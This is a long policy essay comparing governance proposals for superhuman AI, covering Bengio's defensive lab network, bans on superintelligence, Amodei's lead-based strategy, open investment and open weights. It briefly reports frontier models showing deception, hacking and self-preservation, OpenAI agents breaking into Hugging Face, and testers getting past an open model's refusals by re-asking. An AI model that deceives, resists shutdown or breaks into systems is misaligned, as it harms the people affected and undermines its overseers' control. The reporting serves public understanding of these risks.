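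Bengio expects that if one member turned authoritarian, the others would keep the new regime in check because they would have comparable AI. That would protect the other members but do much less for the citizens of the fallen democracy, whose ruler would have a frontier lab on his territory, with its weights and everything the other labs had shared. Although the lab would be legally independent, soldiers could seize it. The network could limit the damage by requiring digital keys from several countries to run a model, but any one of those countries could then block a defence that another urgently needed.

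If one lab produced a rogue AI, that AI would face several others at least as capable, because the labs had been sharing their progress. Whether this makes the world safer depends on how often the defenders would win. Suppose each lab has a 5% chance of producing a rogue AI, and nothing could stop one that came from the world's only advanced lab. The risk of catastrophe with one lab is then 5%. With five labs that fail independently, the chance of at least one rogue AI is

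1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

Five labs are safer than one only if the defenders succeed more than about 78% of the time. At that rate, they fail 22% of the time, which reduces the 23% risk from five labs to roughly 5%, the same as the risk from one.

Sharing safety research should lower the 5% for every lab, which helps Bengio's case. But labs that share methods also share mistakes, so the flaw that turned one AI rogue might be present in the defenders too. Bengio's reply to some supporters of open weights gives another good reason for doubt. They say that many good AIs would defeat a few bad ones, and he answers in the 2024 essay that this depends on whether attack is easier than defence. A rogue AI could choose a weapon that favours the attacker, such as a pathogen released without warning. The same problem applies to his own network, although it could at least prepare its defences in advance.

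Someone would also have to monitor the labs. Under Bengio's plan, the umbrella body would both help fund the labs and set the standards they must meet, so it would have an incentive to overlook failures in projects it had paid for. Outside inspectors would be more impartial, but the body that represents all countries includes the governments from which the labs are keeping secrets. A partial solution is to disclose what the models can do but not how to build them, a distinction Bengio draws for companies. This would let outsiders see how much power the network had accumulated, though they would still have to trust the network about its defensive methods.

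Bengio points to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as a model for such institutions. Countries created it by convention, its host states regulate it, and those states have obligations to the International Atomic Energy Agency. He calls CERN non-governmental, but delegates of its member governments sit on the council that runs it. Governments have shared the laboratory for decades, but they might find it harder to share one that builds superhuman AI, because that AI, unlike a new particle, could help one member defeat another.

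### What exists so far

By December 2026, governments had not created the network, but LawZero resembles one of the member labs Bengio described. It started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio says he founded it in response to signs of deception, hacking and self-preservation in frontier models, and that it would put safety ahead of commercial imperatives.

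In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to LawZero, according to its press release (LawZero, 2026). BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that the money will pay for an office in Berlin and for dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada, which two Canadian data centre companies will help provide. LawZero says its non-profit structure insulates it from both market and government pressure.

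That claim will need checking over time, because in the same report Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, welcomed the grant on the grounds that it would strengthen "sovereign AI capacity" and build safe AI "on Canadian terms". Bengio warned in 2023 that government money could come with conditions that serve national advantage, so he wanted democracies to negotiate the funding together. Having two governments as funders is better than having one in this respect, but Canada and Germany are close allies and neither is home to one of the five largest developers.

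The sums are also small by industry standards. The whole grant is less than half of one per cent of what OpenAI committed to computing power for 2026. Bengio writes in his open letter that LawZero has a plan to secure "billions more", but even 5 billion dollars would be a tenth of that commitment.

LawZero may not have to match that spending. It is designing an AI that estimates whether another system's proposed action would cause harm, and a company could add such a check to a model it had already paid to train. *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, which introduces an interview with him, reports that he also believes his design need not cost more than existing ones. It also gives the critics' reply that frontier AI is advancing so fast, and costs so much to match, that his alternative may arrive too late. This objection applies more to the 2023 network than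 to LawZero, because the network's defensive AIs would have to match a rogue AI from the richest company in the world.

### The case for a ban

Some people think that nobody should build superhuman AI for now, however good the oversight. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. The statement, as given in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would end only once there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and once the public strongly supported going ahead.

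The signatories, who included Bengio, had little else in common. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the Duke and Duchess of Sussex alongside Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, and the Future of Life Institute later put the total at 71,390. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reports the organisers' own polling, in which 64% agreed with the Statement and 5% supported the status quo. Respondents gave up nothing by agreeing, though, and support might fall if a ban delayed a cure that people wanted.

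The argument for a ban starts from the fact that nobody knows how to control a superhuman AI, and that a failure might be irreversible. If a 20-year delay lowered the chance of human extinction from 10% to 2%, it would save an average of more than 650 million of the roughly 8.2 billion people alive, not counting anyone born later. About 60 million people die each year, so an early superhuman AI would have to prevent more than half of all deaths for the whole 20 years to save as many. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny, or that a delay would not reduce it, will get a different result, but the burden of proof seems to be on those who want to go ahead.

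A ban would also deal with abuse of power, because no one can seize an AI that doesn't exist. Licences, outside directors and international laboratories are meant to restrain the people who hold a superhuman AI, but each could fail once the AI had made those people strong enough. A ban can also take effect before a company has spent tens of billions of dollars on a model, whereas a regulator asked to reject a finished model faces investors, customers and perhaps a president who all want it approved.

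On this view, the winner of the race would not gain much either. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, argues that AGI is not inevitable and sets out a plan for preventing it in *How to not build AGI* (Aguirre, 2025). His later essay *Control Inversion* argues that superintelligent agents would "absorb power, not grant it". If he is right, a government that builds one to dominate its rivals is making a mistake, and it would not give up any real advantage by agreeing to stop. This argument loses its force if someone solves the control problem, but the argument that people would abuse such a system then becomes stronger.

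Finally, the risk falls on everyone, but almost nobody has had a say in whether to accept it. Bengio's independent experts could tell the public how dangerous a system is, but technical expertise can't settle how much danger is acceptable in return for faster medical progress.

The Statement is only a few lines long and leaves the practical details open. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superhuman AI, drafted an international agreement that fills them in. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and stop research that leads towards superhuman AI. The agreement could last for decades.

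A workable ban on superhuman AI has to start well below that level. If governments banned only superhuman systems, a company could lawfully build an AI that matched its best researchers, and that AI might develop a superhuman one in a few months. The ban might also have to cover some systems that would never have become superhuman.

### Where the two positions part

Bengio's signature on the Statement shows how much the positions overlap. Both put the burden of proof on the developer, and both would stop the current race. They differ on the following points.

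| | Bengio's conditions | The Statement and MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| What needs approval | Each frontier system, before training and again before deployment | Superhuman AI as a whole |
| Who must agree | Independent experts and a licensing authority | Scientists broadly, and the public |
| Work in the meantime | Developers may build what they can show to be safe, and public labs may build defensive AI | Nobody may build superhuman AI, including public labs |
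| If someone cheats | Several defensive AIs confront the rogue AI | Governments find and stop the project before it succeeds |

The first two differences might matter less than they seem. Experts who certified the first superhuman AI as safe while most of their colleagues disagreed would soon lose credibility. But "broad scientific consensus" has no agreed threshold. A stubborn minority might delay a safe technology for decades, or a government might announce a consensus when it suited its own companies. Bengio's panel would at least have named members who must rule on a particular system.

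Bengio's 2023 proposal and the Statement conflict over defensive AI. His network would secretly build AI smarter than humans, so that the world had a defence if someone else built a rogue one. The Statement's wording makes no exception for this, and scientists could hardly reach a consensus about methods they were not allowed to see. LawZero fits the Statement more easily, because it can publish evidence that its design works and try to build the consensus that would lift the ban, as long as it stays below the limit in the meantime.

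Which side is right about defence depends on whether a group could hide the training of a superhuman AI, which nobody has been able to test. If it could, a ban would leave everyone else without an equal AI to oppose it, and Bengio's plan B would look wise. If training needed so many chips that inspectors would almost certainly notice, the defensive labs would add several new sources of rogue AI to guard against an unlikely one. The second case looks more plausible for the next few years, because frontier training runs occupy enormous data centres, but it becomes less plausible each time someone finds a way to train with fewer chips.

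### Would enforcing a ban also concentrate power?

Critics can argue that a ban would also concentrate power, because someone must inspect data centres, control the sale of chips and punish violators. The states that run the inspections would learn their rivals' secrets and be best placed to run a hidden project of their own. They might also use the rules against ordinary competitors.

The danger is real but much smaller than the one it replaces. Because an inspectorate could stop a training run but not command millions of superhuman workers, a corrupt inspector would still need soldiers, officials and a cooperative public to rule anyone. Inspectors would not need to intrude on private life as long as dangerous training requires large data centres. They would do most of their work at the sites of the few companies that own most of the world's AI chips. Rival states could also inspect each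 other's sites, so neither would have to trust the other or a single world authority.

Bengio's conditions would need much of the same enforcement as a ban, because a regulator would have to find people who train models without a licence. But licence holders would still have the AI, so a ban has the advantage of giving power only to inspectors, rather than to developers as well.

A ban could nevertheless preserve the lead of American companies. If the limit on training lay below the size of models they had already built, they would keep those models and nobody else could catch up. A similar problem arose in 1946, when the United States offered to place the atomic bomb under international control. Bengio attributes the plan's failure to a race that neither side would leave first, but the Soviet Union also refused to let the Americans keep their bombs until the system of control was working.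 To avoid this problem, a ban on superhuman AI would need to limit what the leading companies do with their existing models, or give other countries access to them.

The objection is strongest in the long run. As training becomes cheaper, inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller machines, and tracking chips would no longer be enough to show who was doing what. Governments would have to rely more on controlling research itself, including what scientists may study and publish. An authority with that power could suppress criticism of its own decisions by classifying it as dangerous knowledge. Courts would help, as would having the powers expire on a fixed date unless legislatures renew them, but these safeguards would protect people only in countries where the government obeys its courts. A ten-year ban would carry much less of this risk than a fifty-year one, so even supporters of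 a ban have a reason to want rapid progress on the control problem.

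## The view that a careful company or a democracy should get there first

A ban on superhuman AI works only while every country able to build it obeys. Some people think there is no hope of that, and would rather make sure that somebody careful builds it first. The best known is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he argues that if one company refuses to build very powerful AI, others will build it nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He doesn't see how anyone could persuade them to stop, because the technology is worth so much and nobody could enforce the promise.

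The outcome then depends on who builds superhuman AI. A careful developer with a lead can spend time on safety without being overtaken. If that developer also answers to a democracy, its lead keeps autocracies from using AI to dominate everyone else.

The premise that others will race is partly self-fulfilling, since it gives governments that believe it a reason to race themselves. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. In 2017, China's State Council set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its premier, Li Qiang, sounded more cooperative in July 2025, when he warned against AI becoming an exclusive game for a few countries and companies and proposed a global body for cooperation. China clearly wants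 to lead, but we can't tell from either statement whether it would refuse a pause that also bound the United States.

### A careful company at the frontier

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company makes its competitors more careful too, so Amodei's case for Anthropic doesn't require it to win. Competitors can copy the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and they compete with it for staff. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

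A company at the frontier can also study dangers that weaker models don't pose. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down in 2023 to work on alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and attack computers, so researchers can learn much more from them. Outside researchers could do some of this work, but only if the companies gave them access.

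Competitors are most likely to copy a safety measure when it is cheap. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that detect and block help with biological weapons, and for some models they account for close to 5% of the cost of answering users. Amodei says that only some other companies have adopted classifiers, and he worries that companies will drop them to save money. Customers have little reason to pay extra for protection against an epidemic that a stranger might start. He concludes that this problem needs legislation, so even by his account a careful company's example is not enough.

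Anthropic also adds a competitor to the race. Amodei admits that the Race to the Top works best for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field. He also says that if one company stopped, others would build the technology nearly as fast. Both claims can be true only if a single company adds little to the pace. Nobody can check this, because nobody can observe the industry without Anthropic in it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, thought both it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives.

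### A coalition with a lead in chips

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposes an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority, and would share AI's benefits with countries that supported its strategy to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually be better off accepting the same bargain than continuing to compete.

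Export controls are the most practical part of this plan. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Governments can control chips without trusting China, because only a few companies can make the best ones. In his 2026 essay, Amodei says the resulting delay gives democracies a buffer they can use to build AI more carefully. He expects it to last a few years at most, since China will eventually make its own advanced chips.

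The moral case for the coalition is strong. Like Bengio, Amodei expects AI to free dictators from relying on people who might refuse their orders. He adds that an autocracy could still repress its own people even if there were a balance of power between countries with advanced AI. Anthropic also argues, in its paper on AI leadership in 2028, that democracies must lead because whoever leads can shape the rules.

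Amodei's bargain would be hard for China's rulers to accept, though. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), would wait until the United States was clearly going to win, then offer China a share of the benefits and a guarantee of noninterference in return for limits on the spread of superintelligence. Amodei's coalition, by contrast, would promote democracy, and in 2026 he added that democracies should use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". Rulers who expect to lose power whether or not they sign have little reason to sign, and might instead try to sabotage the leading projects while they still can.

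### One national project

A government could also merge the leading labs into a single project or start its own. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended developing AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

The best argument for merging the American companies' projects under the government is that it would end the race between them. Suppose the leading company is two months ahead of the next one, which is nine months ahead of China. The leader can delay for only two months before a domestic competitor catches up, but a merged project could delay for eleven before China did. On Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025, the merged project would also have three and a half times as much compute as OpenAI alone and roughly three times as much as all of China. Security services could guard one set of weights more easily than five. An elected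 government also has a better claim than a chief executive to decide how the country uses such a system.

But whoever captured a single classified project would control the country's most advanced AI. If an executive at one of five companies secretly trained a model to serve him, the other four would still have comparable AI. Their researchers might notice that something was wrong, and his own staff could resign and work for them. Staff in a single classified project would have nowhere else to do the work, and might go to prison for warning the public. A president would already command the project, and so wouldn't have to seize it.

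The choice therefore comes down to two quantities that nobody has measured:

reduction in the risk of losing control, from the extra time > increase in the risk that someone captures the project

Suppose each extra month of safety work lowers the risk of losing control by half a percentage point. Nine extra months would lower it by 4.5 points, so the merger is worthwhile if it raises the risk of capture by less than that. This assumes that the project uses the months for safety. A president who feared China might instead use the pooled chips to go faster, and the country would then take on the extra risk of capture without gaining any safety.

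Governments could gain much of the same time without a merger. Amodei's September essay proposes that companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. He says some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support. If inspectors could detect violations, this would be better than a single project, because it would restrain all the companies and leave several of them able to check one another. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists takeover by the humans who control superintelligence among the main dangers. It recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties.

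### Having a lead and spending it

All three versions need a lead large enough to be useful. In a pitch to investors quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Anthropic predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" afterwards. There is little sign of that yet. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (reported by Lotz, 2026, in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

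*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what leading in AI means. A country might be ahead in some capabilities and behind in others, and a slightly better model doesn't obviously outweigh a rival's factories, energy and engineers. Amodei's reply is that AI will increasingly design its own successors, so the country in front could pull further ahead. If he is right, a lead of a few months could become very valuable, but a month's delay would also give up more ground because progress would be faster.

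Anthropic has begun to give up a little of its own lead. It delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days.

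Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much time these measures would buy. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Its model gives the following median delays:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
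| 60–90-day wait for all frontier models, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is so small because the company's other research continues during those six weeks, and any better algorithms it produces can go straight into the next model. All these estimates are very uncertain, but for this reason the one for the training delay is probably the right order of magnitude.

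Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait almost worthless, because even over six generations of models the waits would add up to only 84 days. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects instead that slowing down helps China take the lead.

Both complaints point to the same weakness, which is that a lead helps with safety only if it lasts longer than the safety work takes. Amodei believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, but China's models may be no more than nine months behind, so the present lead looks too short even by his estimate. Tighter export controls might lengthen it, and AI might speed up the safety research. But Lifland expects that research to take many years even with AI's help, far longer than any lead the United States is likely to have. Evan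 Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that the company doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

Amodei includes coordination with China as the final step of his September plan, and he applauds the White House for moving to set up a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents. But he rejects a pause, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If that failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without letting China win. He therefore accepts the case for staying ahead only as a fallback. This order seems more sensible, because a country that tries diplomacy first can still race afterwards, provided that it doesn't lose its lead in the attempt.

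### Keeping the leader accountable

Someone who is careful while competing may become less careful after winning. Amodei takes this danger seriously, including in his own industry. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among the groups that might use AI to seize power, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. The companies have the chips, the best models and the expertise, and some could try to "brainwash" tens or hundreds of millions of users. He places them last because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so much of what they would need to do would be illegal or at least very suspicious.

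The ranking probably understates the danger from companies. Amodei says he worries about whoever has the most access to AI, the most political power or a history of repression, and companies have the most access. They become more dangerous when they work closely with a government, because the partnership combines their AI with the government's soldiers and police. A coalition that wants military superiority needs such a partnership. The Decoder noticed the same tension in an essay Amodei published in June 2026, which presents the state as both a legitimate protector and a possible instrument of tyranny.

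His answer is to limit what the winners may do. He would have democracies use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic opponents, and he would rule out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that there will be too few "fingers on the button", and he suggests that branches of government other than the executive may have to supervise them. Companies could publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware or let individuals use huge amounts of computing power without accountability. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors with roughly the same access as employees.

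Like Bengio's conditions, these limits would work only while somebody could enforce them. A company or president with a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overcome all opposition, could ignore them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before AI begins to accelerate research dramatically. Anyone who wants a careful leader should therefore want laws on inspection and oversight before supporting a larger lead. Amodei is asking for the laws and the lead at the same time, and by his own account US policymakers have largely rejected even modest regulation.

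### Letting the world buy shares

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes leaving development to one or more companies and encouraging people all over the world to buy shares in them, so that more people have a stake in the winner. The companies would have stronger internal governance than usual and would follow government rules on responsible development. Governments would reduce the risk of expropriation so that foreign investors could trust that they would keep their shares. Countries could add international agreements where useful and possible.

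A foreign government or pension fund that owned part of the leading company would profit from its success, and would have less reason to sabotage it or pay for a competitor. Bostrom argues that his model is more inclusive and practical than projects based on the Manhattan Project, CERN or Intelsat, the intergovernmental satellite organisation, especially if AGI arrives soon. It could start quickly because stock markets and property law already exist. He calls it basically the status quo and says he isn't proposing it with great conviction. Anthropic moved a little closer to the model in November 2026, when its shares began trading publicly.

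Open investment would spread profits more widely than power. Amodei imagines AI companies, chipmakers and related firms reaching a combined value of about $30 trillion. An equal split among 8.2 billion people would give each around $3,700, a great deal of money in a poor country, but most of the gains would go to the rich because people buy shares with money they already have. Richer shareholders would also have more votes, and even a majority of shareholders could not inspect the weights or see what the model was doing for the company's executives. Stronger corporate governance would have to let outsiders do both.

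The proposal also conflicts with the coalition strategy. Bostrom wants wide international ownership, which would do most to calm the race if it included investors in China. But in September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by entities in China and other restricted regions. If the United States applied similar rules to shareholders, the people with the strongest reason to fear an American lead would have no stake in it. Even if they could invest, they would depend on American courts to protect their shares, and an American president could be tempted to confiscate those shares just as the company gained decisive power.

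## The view that advanced AI should be spread widely

Some people want advanced AI itself to be widely distributed. They think the world would be safest if so many people, companies and states held comparable AI that none of them could dominate the rest. Distributing shares in a leading AI company, by contrast, would give people part of its profits, but they still could not run its model without permission.

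### Why many holders might be safer than a few

Suppose a president uses AI to write propaganda, search for compromising material on judges and plan arrests. If only his office has a strong model, his opponents must respond with human staff. But if the opposition, the newspapers and the courts have equally good models, they can expose the propaganda and prepare legal challenges as quickly as he can act. He still commands the police, but AI no longer adds much to his advantage. Similarly, a government is less likely to threaten a neighbour whose AI matches its own.

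Restricting access means that somebody must decide who gets the AI. Anthropic and OpenAI at first chose which organisations could use their strongest cybersecurity models. In July 2026, the CNBC story *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* reported that the US government had begun to make those choices itself and had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases. There were good reasons for caution, since such models can find ways into other people's computers. But a government that can withhold the best AI for safety reasons could later use that power for political ends, such as denying access to a hostile newspaper.

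In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that scarcity also creates single points of failure. They cite the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread so far because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. If most hospitals and banks relied on the same AI model, a single flaw or secret loyalty in it would expose them all. A policy of keeping AI scarce can also fail suddenly if someone steals the weights or discovers a cheaper way to train, which would leave a society that had relied on scarcity with few other defences.

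Finally, defences may improve when more people can work on them. Programs called fuzzers feed software unusual inputs until it crashes, which reveals flaws far faster than an unaided person could. Anyone can download a fuzzer, but Kapoor and Narayanan's May 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), points out that fuzzers became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they test. Some safety research also requires a model's weights, which outsiders can get only if the developer publishes or shares them.

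### What different people want to spread

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, is the best-known defender of open weights. He expects people to get most of their information through AI assistants, and he doesn't want a few companies to decide what those assistants tell everyone. He thinks democracies will need varied assistants for the same reason they need a varied press. Open models would let any country or community build its own assistant. LeCun also considers today's language models a long way from human intelligence, so he sees little danger in publishing them. That second reason has weakened in 2026, as such models have learned to break into computers and solve old mathematical problems.

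Many companies defend open weights on commercial grounds. Microsoft's industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 2026) argues that open models lower costs and free customers from dependence on one supplier. It adds that closed models can fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Nvidia, Meta and Palantir were among the first to sign. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined within days, although they sell mostly closed models, and that Anthropic did not sign.

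The signatures are weak evidence that publishing frontier models is safe, since several of the signatories keep their own best models secret. Others would profit directly, such as Nvidia, which sells more chips when more organisations run their own AI. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that, in the same month, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, called a world dominated by open weights "a dystopian hellscape". Artzi (2026) complains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest on all sides has taken over the debate.

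In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and software that a computer can prove correct. These protect people without requiring a world authority to decide who deserves protection. Buterin does not want to publish everything regardless of danger, and in 2025 he suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power for a year or two as a last resort.

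### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to adopt new technology. They do not think this delay protects against misuse, since a criminal can use a new model immediately. To deal with misuse, they recommend resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They reject nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI.

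Narayanan and Kapoor begin by arguing that safety training can't teach a model to recognise every harmful request, because whether a request is harmful often depends on facts the model doesn't have. Someone who asks for a persuasive email may be advertising shoes or stealing passwords, and the text could be the same. They conclude that the main defences must be outside the model, in email filters, browser warnings and staff training, which work whether the criminal used an open model, a closed one or none.

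Like critics of a long ban, they think nonproliferation would become steadily more oppressive as training got cheaper. In the 2026 follow-up, they estimate that restrictions delay wide access by a few months at most. They point out that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Encryption later made online banking possible. This history is a fair reason to doubt officials' foresight, but the comparison is limited because encryption mostly protects its user, and an AI that designs weapons could help its user kill other people.

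Even a delay of a few months also helps if defenders use it well. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this, and say that voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. They also admit that governments have invested far too little in resilience, and that schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended. This is a serious problem for their policy, because a hospital may need years to replace its old computers, while a company can publish a model in an afternoon. Until the defences are in place, people bear the risks of wide access without the protection that was supposed to make it acceptable.

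Their most important concession is that open releases and competition, which would help if AI is a normal technology, might make a superintelligence harder to control. They would cautiously encourage both for now and be ready to change course if the evidence changed. But a government could change course only for models not yet published. Their policy is therefore reasonable if dangerous abilities arrive gradually and with some warning, but not if the last model published before the change is already too dangerous.

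### Who gains from talk of superintelligence

Some critics think the argument about superhuman AI serves those who already have power. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), observes that the loudest warnings come from the people building the systems. When executives warn that AI could end humanity, they present themselves as the only people responsible enough to be trusted with it. These warnings attract enormous investment and make ordinary questions about wages or pollution look trivial. Once everyone accepts that the technology is inevitable, they also stop asking whether anyone should build it.

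James O'Sullivan, who teaches at University College Cork, says this shift of attention hurts the people whom AI already harms. He describes Amazon warehouse workers whose handheld devices time their movements, and content moderators traumatized by viewing abuse so that AI can learn to filter it. Governments could help both groups now, without first resolving any questions about superintelligence. He also argues that money decided the struggle over Altman's dismissal, because Microsoft, OpenAI's main funder, offered to hire him and anyone who followed him.

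This account convincingly explains what executives gain from frightening predictions, but that gain is little evidence of whether the predictions are true. A tobacco company would have profited from warnings that a rival's product was poisonous even if the warnings were true. The account also doesn't fit Bengio well, because he asks for binding rules and urges researchers to leave the companies, though he too has something to gain, since fear of rogue AI helps LawZero raise money. The distinction between present and hypothetical harm has also become less clear since O'Sullivan wrote, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and harmed the company.

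O'Sullivan wants to spread decision-making power rather than model weights. He proposes citizens' assemblies with real authority over police use of AI, public or cooperative ownership of computing power, and limits on the most dangerous research. He would also let governments require developers to show that their systems are safe before deploying them, which is close to one of Bengio's conditions. Sharing decisions in this way would give citizens a say in how the police use AI, which open weights do not.

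### Who publishes open weights in 2026

Chinese companies publish the strongest open models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). In July, Moonshot AI published Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. It ranked third in overall intelligence on Artificial Analysis's tests, behind closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Moonshot followed it with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) calls the largest open model in the world.

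Xinhua says Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over a year, and argues that they challenge an oligopoly of closed Western companies. Xinhua is a state news agency, but American customers' choices support part of its claim. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that American businesses, from start-ups to the largest corporations, increasingly use Chinese open models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the leading American ones.

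Publishing a model's weights makes commercial sense for a company short of chips. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it lacked the computing power to serve them. Once the weights were public, other companies could run the model on their own machines. The House committees also see a Chinese state strategy of offering cheap models to make the world dependent on them. The committees report that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. Both explanations can be true, because a government can subsidise what a company already wants to do.

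Wide access therefore depends heavily on a few Chinese companies and on what their government allows. In October, China's commerce ministry proposed that developers obtain approval before sharing frontier models abroad. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, think people overreacted to the proposal, because the draft provides for automatic approval of open-source technologies, but the same procedure could later become a barrier. They also see Western open models recovering. If China stopped releasing models, existing copies would keep working but would gradually fall behind newer models.

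American policy is oddly lenient towards domestic open models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the framework, that a White House framework of August 2026 asks developers to submit the most cyber-capable closed models for voluntary testing before release but exempts American open-weight models. Officials may extend the tests to open models that make a breakthrough. It would make more sense to start with open models, since their developers cannot correct a mistake after release.

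### Good owners and permanent copies

Bengio accepted in 2024 that open models might be doing more good than harm at the time, because they let academics study AI safety, but he objects to publishing the weights of an AI that matches or exceeds humans. He doubts that many good AIs would defeat a few bad ones, and he argues that an owner's good intentions do not guarantee that an AI will behave well. If a model has a hidden flaw, every copy has it too, even when the people running the copies mean well.

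Bengio's reply is correct as long as nobody has solved the control problem, but it counts against closed models too. A company that runs a million copies of a flawed model in its own data centres has multiplied the flaw. The reply is therefore a better argument against building the AI at all than against publishing it. Publication does make the problem worse in one way, because nobody can switch off all the copies once someone discovers the flaw.

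Evidence from 2026 strongly supports his concern about permanence. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute tested open models on hacking tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past these refusals by asking again a few times. Removing all the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model costs a few thousand dollars in computing power, according to the House committees. An American developer had found that model about as good at building cyberattacks as Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

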